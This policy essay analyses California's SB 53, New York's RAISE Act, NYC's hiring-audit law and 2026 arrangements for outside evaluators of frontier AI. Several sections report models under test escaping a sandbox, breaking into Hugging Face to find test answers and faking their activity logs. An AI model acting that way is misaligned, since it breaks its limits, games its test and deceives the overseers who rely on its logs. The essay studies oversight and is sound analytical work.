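SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the European Union's line. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and have more duties, which National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out:

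- Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report when it releases a new model and reports critical safety incidents to the state.
- A large frontier developer also publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risks and updates it at least once a year. Its transparency reports have to include the results of its safety assessments.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large frontier developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks from using its models inside the company.

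Only the attorney general can sue over a violation of these duties. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to it.

SB 53 covers companies that build the largest models, but most of the harms that concern people focused on the near term happen when organizations use models. The law doesn't require an employer to disclose anything when it screens job applicants with a small model, or a public agency when it uses one to decide who gets benefits. People disagree separately about whether computing power is a sensible way to decide who the law covers.

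The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the law further. It covers only the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also come from a listed source, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. If faulty software wrongly withheld $10,000 each from 200,000 people, they would lose $2 billion, but this wouldn't meet the definition.

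California has a separate rule for some of what the near-term side wants to know. According to the summary of existing law that the Legislature attached to SB 53, developers of generative AI must post documentation about their training data. This is an example of what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalized coexistence. Each side gets its own disclosure rule, so they don't have to agree on what a dangerous model is. This works reasonably well for documents that companies publish on a schedule. Incident reports are harder to divide this way, because the same event can interest both sides.

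### Which incidents count

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them. It kept them in an isolated environment with one internal service that fetched software from outside. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local.

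OpenAI didn't have to report this under SB 53. At a hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold". The reason becomes clear from the way the list of reportable incidents changed before the bill passed:

| Event | July 2025 version | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or alters a model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
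| A developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or damage to property | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | Reportable | Reportable |
| A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring | Reportable, except in tests designed to provoke this | Same exception, and the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |
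| A model first reaches a dangerous capability | Reportable | Not reportable |

The July version defined property to include intangible property, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have been reportable if that definition had stayed. The last row is close to the first measure Kokotajlo and Ball proposed, except that companies would have told the attorney general, not the public.

The row on deception is harder to apply. METR investigated the attack with OpenAI's permission and found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. That sounds like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but this seems debatable, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking. The company could still argue that the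 faked logs didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A drafter could avoid most of this by defining an incident by what the AI system did. For example, a rule could cover any case in which a system gets into somebody else's computers without permission, even during testing and even if nobody was hurt. This would give people with the long-term outlook their warning signs and people with the near-term outlook a record of companies harming outsiders. The rule would also cover the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. It wouldn't cover software that wrongly cuts off benefits, so the near-term side would need a second kind of incident, reported by the agencies and companies that use AI.

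### How fast, and to whom

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* points out that the law doesn't define "discover". This could matter more than the number of days. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. If such an incident were reportable and the 15 days began with the first irregularity, the report would have been due before the attack became public. If they began when OpenAI understood what had happened, it would have been due weeks later. A rule could instead start the 15 days when a company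 has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, and let it correct the report afterwards.

A drafter also has to decide whether incident reports go to officials or to the public. California chose officials and exempted the reports from public-records requests. Starting in 2027, the state will instead produce a yearly summary of anonymized and aggregated information, which must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, according to the California Legislature. California requires companies to disclose data breaches when they are hacked, as KQED notes, but it has no equivalent public disclosure rule for a company whose AI hacks others.

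Here the law itself keeps the reports private, whereas the worry in the earlier invented example was that companies would keep too much secret. The state could reduce the problem with little effort by publishing, every few months, how many reports of each kind it had received.

### Whistleblowers

If a company decides that an event isn't reportable, outsiders may learn of it only from an employee. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against covered employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and can recover lawyers' fees if she wins. Once she shows that her disclosure probably contributed to her punishment, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have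 treated her the same way without the disclosure. SB 53 also requires an anonymous channel for raising concerns inside the company.

The main weakness is the narrow definition of who is covered. The July version included contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members if they worked on catastrophic risk. The final law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) criticises this late narrowing in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

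"Illusion" may be a bit strong. California already protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety policy often broke no law, so an employee who reported this might have had no protection. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the older law should now protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports that her company violated its framework. She is still unprotected if she reports a serious danger that breaks no rule, which is the case that most worries people with the long-term outlook. SB 53 adds no protection for someone who finds that a model treats applicants of different races differently, though the older law protects her if the discrimination is illegal.

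### New York's version

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, but companies don't have to comply until the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

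The amended act closely follows California's SB 53 and shares several of its definitions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that both laws use revenue to decide which developers count as large. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the amended act less punitive than the 2025 version, which set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Fisher Phillips also contrasts it with most state AI laws, which deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

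New York's law differs from California's in two ways that could matter in practice. Companies must disclose an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. As Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, can also write rules. In California, the Department of Technology can only advise the legislature on changing who the law covers.

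A coalition that can't agree on a detail may be tempted to leave it to such an office. The law can then be kept up to date without another vote, but whoever runs the office will decide the disputed detail. People with the near-term outlook have particular reason to be careful, because an office created by a law on catastrophic risk will probably hire people who study catastrophic risk.

### Do the two outlooks lobby together?

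Three organisations outside the legislature formally sponsored SB 53. Encode and the Secure AI Project campaign on AI safety, while Economic Security California Action works mainly on economic security. The Assembly committee also listed TechEquity Action and the children's media group Common Sense Media as supporters. Opponents included the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

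So the supporters did come from both outlooks, but the letter that the Secure AI Project sent with a coalition of technology equity groups gives mostly one side's reasons. It covers hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and collecting evidence on them, but doesn't include discrimination or surveillance among the risks the bill would address. The equity groups may have agreed with all of it, or may just have wanted companies to disclose more. CalCompute may also have helped win their support, since the bill called for the cluster to be "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" and gave labour organisations and consumer advocates places on the body that would plan it.

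AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, addresses the near-term side's concerns. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also chaired the committee that tried to make SB 53, a bill on catastrophic risk, stricter by adding audits, capability thresholds and 24-hour reports. The committee noted that people had objected to audits in both bills because there weren't yet enough qualified auditors. Two camps can come together because they face the same opponents, even if they have little else in common.

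A letter of support takes an organisation very little effort, so the names on one bill are weak evidence of an alliance. It would be stronger evidence if the organisations behind SB 53, the catastrophe bill, had also lobbied for AB 1018, the automated decisions bill. If equity groups supported SB 53 but AI safety groups stayed away from AB 1018, the equity groups would be getting little in return for their support. Someone deciding whether to join such a coalition can compare the supporters that the legislature lists for each bill and check which of them sponsored it or testified, since that takes real work.

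### What companies have disclosed

In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. The company said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, it would assign the model a tier from one to three, and each tier would require particular safeguards.

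Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, argues that this broke the law at least three times. OpenAI says it is confident it complied. It did publish assessments under an older internal policy and rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", the highest level, but that policy has no category for loss of control.

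If the Midas Project is right, three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. The case also shows that companies that write their own rules have an incentive to keep them vague. OpenAI is open to this accusation because its framework was specific enough for an outsider to check. A company that promised only to "consider appropriate safeguards" would be much harder to catch. A law can reduce this incentive by listing what every framework has to contain, for example a result for each type of risk at every release. The state doesn't have to decide what result is good enough to do this.

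Even less is known about incidents. The public can't yet tell whether companies have reported any under SB 53, because the reports are confidential and the first yearly summary isn't due until 2027. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Public information about incidents comes mostly from other sources. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack itself, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. None of these triggered the law. Reuters tied OpenAI to another incident, in which agents took over a German website in May.

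California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then used older powers against OpenAI. He opened an investigation and subpoenaed more information about cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that the state wants a court to impose civil penalties and force OpenAI to change its practices, and that Bonta accuses the company of withholding details about dozens of other incidents. His office counts 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

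The claims rest on public nuisance and on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers businesses of every kind. Bonta rejected the long-term side's usual way of talking about such events, dismissing "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blaming a company culture that put growth before safety, as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Someone who fears rogue AI can still support the suit, because winning it would make companies contain their models better. In this case, a general law against unfair business practices has been more useful to people who worry about loss of control than the disclosure law written with that danger in mind.

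### Does disclosure replace stronger rules?

The history of SB 53 gives some support to the campaigners' fear that mild laws use up the political will for strong ones. After the Hugging Face attack, Mission Local asked Newsom's office about his veto of SB 1047, and a spokesperson answered that Newsom had signed SB 53. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and a former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have put the state's AI policy about two years ahead.

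Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, so SB 53 didn't displace it. The more realistic alternative to the final SB 53 was its July version, which required audits from 2030 and covered a broader list of incidents. Newsom might not have signed that version, and Wiener told KQED that he had worked with the governor to write a bill Newsom would sign.

Supporters of disclosure reply that policymakers need the information to write later rules. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that safety reports would let policymakers design better-targeted regulation. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy and write that it "should not be the final chapter". They aren't neutral, since one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the group whose advice the law follows and has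 since joined Anthropic. But they do say that California has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Events since July partly support them. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants the state to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information. That is different from requiring companies to report such incidents. In September, Wiener, who wrote SB 53, was still asking for more. He and legislators from New York and Illinois called on the leading AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). New York also kept its 72-hour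 deadline when it brought the rest of its law closer to California's.

The information behind OpenAI's request came from a hacked company that noticed the intrusion and a developer that chose to publish an account, not from SB 53. A disclosure law can lead to stronger rules only if companies have to disclose the events that would justify those rules, and California's law missed the most important such event of its first year. A coalition that accepts disclosure as a first step should therefore use most of its bargaining power on the list of reportable incidents. It should also ask for a fixed date on which legislators must review that list against the incidents that have occurred.

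## Designing audits and outside evaluations

Disclosure rules rely on companies to describe themselves, and the Hugging Face attack showed how much California's law lets them withhold. In an audit, someone else examines the company. People of both outlooks support this, but they often want the auditor to do different jobs when they ask for an "independent audit". If a law doesn't specify which job it requires, auditors will probably do the easier one.

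### Two jobs with one name

People with the near-term outlook mostly want auditors to find out whether a system already in use treats people unfairly. The auditor needs records of the system's decisions and should also talk to the people affected, since the records won't show, for example, who gave up on a form that their screen reader couldn't handle. Deb Raji, a researcher who has audited AI systems, argued at a 2024 workshop that audits should cover all the software, staff and procedures around a system. She also wanted to prohibit some uses of AI outright, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024).

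People with the long-term outlook mostly want to know whether a new model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one way to investigate this. The developer makes a specific safety claim, for example that its training didn't reward a model for secretly working against the company. Outside evaluators then go into the company and try to prove the claim false. They can't interview people who were harmed, such as rejected applicants, because the harm they are looking for hasn't happened yet.

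Anyone drafting an audit rule has to make six choices, and the two jobs call for different answers:

| Choice | Checking a system in use for unfair treatment | Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Differences between groups in who gets selected, refused or misjudged | Limits on abilities, and the developer's own safety claims |
| Access | Decision records, the staff who use the system, the people it affects | Unreleased models, training data, internal logs, researchers |
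| Timing | After people start using it, then regularly | During training and before release |
| Who pays | Usually the employer or the software vendor | Usually the developer or a charity |
| Who sees the result | Everyone, especially the people affected | Everyone sees the conclusions, but some evidence stays secret |
| After a failure | Repair or withdraw the system, compensate people | Add safeguards, delay the release or stop training |

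It is hard to decide when to test AI systems, both for harms in everyday use and for loss of control. An auditor can test a hiring tool on made-up applicants, but a system may behave differently in an office than in a laboratory. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, mentions a METR trial in which programmers expected AI tools to save them time but took longer with them. For loss of control, even a test just before release can be too late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.

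Bias audits and tests for dangerous capabilities also need different levels of secrecy. Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that readers can trust a result only if evaluators explain what they measured, how they did it and in what setting. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, notes that openness about methods can conflict with preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. A description of how someone got a model to design a pathogen is partly a set of instructions for doing it, a risk that doesn't arise with a table of hiring rates.

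### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of hiring software. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and give candidates ten business days' notice before using the tool on them.

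The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates the share of candidates the tool selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of these, then divides each share by the share for the group the tool selects most often. If the tool selects 50% of white candidates and 38% of Black candidates, the "impact ratio" for Black candidates is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. However, Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.76 has complied with it and can keep using the tool unless another law forbids it. The audit doesn't cover age or disability.

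City rules also let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose ten employers have the same number of applicants from each group and select white candidates at the same rate. At nine of them the impact ratio for Black candidates is 0.95. At the tenth it is 0.5, meaning Black candidates are half as likely as white candidates to be selected. All ten employers can post the combined ratio of (9 × 0.95 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.905, which looks fine.

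In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues tested how well the law was working by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The study doesn't show that nearly every employer was breaking the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether its software "substantially" assists a decision. If it decides that a recruiter always has the final say, it posts nothing, and an outsider can't tell it apart from an employer that uses no such software or one that ignores the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8, and suggest that employers' discretion may explain this too, since an employer with a bad result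 has a good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

The New York State Comptroller later examined how the city enforced the law, in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

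Relying on complaints was a poor choice for this law in particular, because candidates can't complain about a tool unless they know an employer used one, and most employers don't post the notice that should tell them. Employers also had little reason to expect that anyone would check, which was probably a bigger problem than the size of the fines. A fine can reach $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use counts separately, so a year of unlawful use could cost an employer more than half a million dollars.

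The law could have required every employer above a certain size to state in one line each year whether it uses software to score or rank candidates. Failing to file would then be a violation, and an employee could report a false "no". The law could also have said what happens below a particular ratio, for example that the employer has to justify the tool to the city or stop using it.

This case is worth studying even for someone who only cares about catastrophic risk, because a law that lets a developer decide whether its model is dangerous enough to need an audit would have the same defect.

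### Embedded evaluators

Frontier developers had worked with outside evaluators for years, but in 2026 developers began promising much deeper access. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company temporarily and see much of what its staff see. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made the same promise and spoke of "employee-like access".

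On 18 September a network of evaluation organisations published its terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five:

- Independence. Evaluators keep editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Frontier companies don't own them, don't give them other significant business and don't make payment depend on the findings.
- Several evaluators. Each company brings in organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
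- Openness. Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. The company can redact only for specific reasons, such as privacy, security and intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
- Protection. The company doesn't sue or otherwise punish evaluators for reasonable work that makes it look bad, and their funding doesn't depend on pleasing it.
- Access. Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar work would see, and can talk to staff alone.

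People with both outlooks signed, all as individuals, and this is about as close as the two groups have come to a joint position on audits. The signatories include Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and is known for exposing racial and gender bias in face-analysis software, and Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned about AI catastrophe, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project also signed, as did Arvind Narayanan, who thinks Kokotajlo's forecasts are badly wrong.

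The signatories could all agree to the letter partly because it doesn't say which harms evaluators should look for. It asks for evaluations of "AI risks" and of significant incidents of real-world harm, across "priority risk areas" that it doesn't name. This is a fairly good incompletely theorized agreement because its conditions are specific enough to check whether a company has met them. But the letter covers only frontier companies, not the employers and public agencies that use AI, and none of the five conditions gives affected people a way to be heard. Signatories focused on near-term harms got less on those points than they usually ask for.

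Researchers at two American think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations, organised another letter in October, *Trust Needs Evidence*. Its signatories include company staff and government representatives as well as academics. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier 2026) reports that the letter calls for shared standards so that people can compare evaluations from different countries. Without such standards, an evaluator could meet every condition in the September letter and still produce a result that nobody can compare with anyone else's.

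### What the companies have agreed to

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of voluntary commitments. The companies agree to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that it lets the companies decide how much oversight they get and what it covers.

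The commitment became slightly firmer on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December "to monitor model safety". By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance.

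So the auditors may arrive a month before the controls they would presumably check. An auditor could help design the controls during that month, but would then be judging its own work. The White House's statement, as Reuters summarises it, also doesn't say what the auditors can see, whether they will publish anything or what happens if they find a problem. The companies do promise controls to stop models getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", which gives some idea of what the audits would cover. People of both outlooks have reason to want these controls after the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches, but they don't help a person whom a model has treated unfairly.

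A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with almost anyone. As in New York, outsiders will learn little from seeing that a company has hired an auditor unless the company also publishes what it hired the auditor to do.

OpenAI has published a good deal about this. On 16 November it announced agreements with four assessors, which it says also support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, goes through the terms:

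| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and reward | One training run, although METR had proposed a much broader survey |
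| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The assessments look useful, and no law required OpenAI to arrange them. But they don't give the assessors employee-like access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to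 other employees, that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Zvi also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Of these jobs, it is the closest to an ordinary audit, because it compares what a company does with what it has said it will do. Such a check would have been useful in California, where the Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaking its published framework.

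### Access and the time to use it

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why access matters. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on loss of control, expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because they noticed gaps in the data. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have written their report without the fuller set.

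The researchers assessing OpenAI also had far too much to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, although they thought the agents' judgement was significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral source, but here it relies on the researchers' own writing.) A law that gives auditors a right to documents should therefore also set a minimum time for reading them.

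Even with more access, evaluators couldn't certify that a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results are hard to generalize beyond the setting of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that people don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that results vary more for groups of agents than for single models.

### Independence from whom?

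A company that chooses its evaluator, pays it and decides whether to invite it back can influence the report without asking for a change. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. The firm overlooked signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed. They also cite research finding that financial audits are systematically biased towards results that managers like, so the problem doesn't depend on anyone being corrupt.

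Access can create the same pressure even without payment. Reuters quotes Chowdhury as saying that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost." METR and Redwood were unusually frank about this. They said that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted their report. They still stood by their findings on Hugging Face and said that, apart from the redacted material, the edits they made after OpenAI's feedback removed nothing important to their conclusions.

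Companies have also wanted a say in what evaluators publish. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control, although both had publicly promised evaluators independence. Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already works with decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information, doesn't seek to approve the whole text, and lets evaluators disclose that it has made major redactions.

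The companies' worry about trade secrets is legitimate, since an evaluator could take a training method to a rival. But as one of Reuters' sources points out, the details a company most wants to protect are often the ones a reader needs to judge the risk. Apollo's agreement has a sensible partial solution. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

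*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, argues that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members grew on money from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on extinction risk. It also argues that people move between these groups, their funders and the AI companies. Bak-Coleman makes an exception for a few members, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. He considers the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity a crank claim, which probably makes him less sympathetic to these organisations, but his point doesn't depend on that opinion. An evaluator that is free of a company's influence can still share its donors' outlook, which will affect what it chooses to look for.

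Bak-Coleman followed this with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), a critique of AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. He argues that the standard misses an evaluator's recent employment and pending job offers, lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and can't address the fear of losing future access. He imagines a man who helps found an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and then sets up an evaluation group with money from their father, who was asked to invest in the company. Halfway through the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at the company.

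Most of these gaps have familiar remedies. A law can require evaluators to name their donors and any stakes the donors hold in AI companies. It can also bar evaluators from working for a company for a year or two after assessing it, though they may dislike this because few other employers need their skills.

Future access is a harder problem because, as long as companies choose their evaluators, an evaluator that wants to be chosen again has a reason to soften its criticism. A regulator could remove most of that incentive by keeping a list of qualified evaluators, assigning them to companies and paying them from a fee charged to every frontier developer. The evaluators would then depend on the regulator, which is a risk if the government wants a favourable report on a national champion. Requiring several evaluators, as the September letter demands, would help because three organisations are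 harder to pressure than one.

### Four letters and few shared names

*Minimum Conditions* and *Trust Needs Evidence* were among four open letters on AI oversight that came out between July and October 2026. Jason Pielemeier, who directs the Global Network Initiative, an organisation that works on human rights and technology, compared all four in November:

| Letter (2026) | Organisers | Signatures | Emphasis |
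|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July) | Employees of frontier companies, with two non-profits | 1,386 | Government help to buy time and strengthen oversight |
| *Minimum Conditions* (September) | AI Evaluator Forum | More than 200 | Terms for embedded evaluators |
| *Trust Needs Evidence* (October) | Researchers at two US think tanks | 141 | Principles for independent evaluation, comparable across countries |
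| *Centering Human Rights* (October) | MAP-AI, a project on participation in AI governance | 84 | Inclusive oversight based on human rights |

Pielemeier finds that all four letters respond to the pace of AI development and treat independent oversight as essential. Three also call for shared standards. But few people signed more than one letter, their priorities differ, and the organisers worked at nearly the same time without coordinating. He takes this as a sign that the field lacks coherence.

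The small overlap is weaker evidence of division than it seems. Only employees of frontier companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, and people who sign one letter often don't hear about the next. Pielemeier also has a stake in the matter, because his organisation co-leads MAP-AI and wants partnerships with the other groups. Still, *Centering human rights in AI governance* (2026), a MAP-AI letter that came mostly from people living outside the rich countries, called for oversight that autumn, and so did the people who test frontier models. It is telling that neither group seems to have asked the other to help write its letter.

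They also disagree about who should write the criteria. The MAP-AI signatories think assessments work better when companies, civil society, academics and technical experts develop the framework together. The evaluators' letter protects an evaluator's freedom to choose its own methods. A community group that wants a say in what auditors look for could see that freedom as another way to exclude the group. An evaluator could reply that if a committee has to approve each test, a company on the committee will vote against tests it doesn't like.

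An audit can give each side most of what it wants if a broad group decides which harms it has to cover and the auditor decides how to test for them. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, propose a similar combination. They want developers to release new systems only after independent testing against agreed thresholds, and the common baseline for safety to rest on international human rights law.

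### Provisions that serve both outlooks

Legal protection for outside researchers is probably the easiest provision to agree on. Companies' terms of use often forbid what testers have to do. To check whether a model will produce racist abuse or help with weapons, a tester has to ask it to, and can lose their account or get a letter from a lawyer for doing so. In March 2024 more than 200 researchers, including Raji, asked companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish good-faith testing, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers at the workshop where Raji spoke, which included people from industry and academia, agreed that such protection is needed.

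A safe harbor costs the state almost nothing, and nobody has to agree about which harms matter, because each researcher tests for what worries her. The long-term side may reasonably want one exception. A researcher who finds a way to extract dangerous instructions should have to tell the company and give it time to fix the problem before publishing anything. People who study discrimination can accept that if it applies only to findings of this kind and the company can't extend the deadline indefinitely.

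Rules on auditors' independence also suit people with either outlook. People with the near-term outlook suspect that evaluators share the interests and beliefs of their funders. People with the long-term outlook fear that an evaluator who needs to be invited back will play down an alarming result. Requiring evaluators to disclose donors, clients and job offers addresses part of each worry. The AEF-1 standard has gaps, but evaluators already use it for both kinds of concern. The Forum's list of early adopters includes a Transluce evaluation concerned with mental health and METR's report on frontier risks.

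Publishing methods is a little harder because some details may need to stay secret. A workable rule would require every auditor to publish what it set out to measure, how long it had, what it couldn't see and how sure it is of its findings. The auditor could withhold test questions that would teach someone to do harm or let a developer train its model to pass. A second evaluator should be able to see whatever is withheld, since otherwise an auditor could easily hide a bad test by calling it too dangerous to publish.

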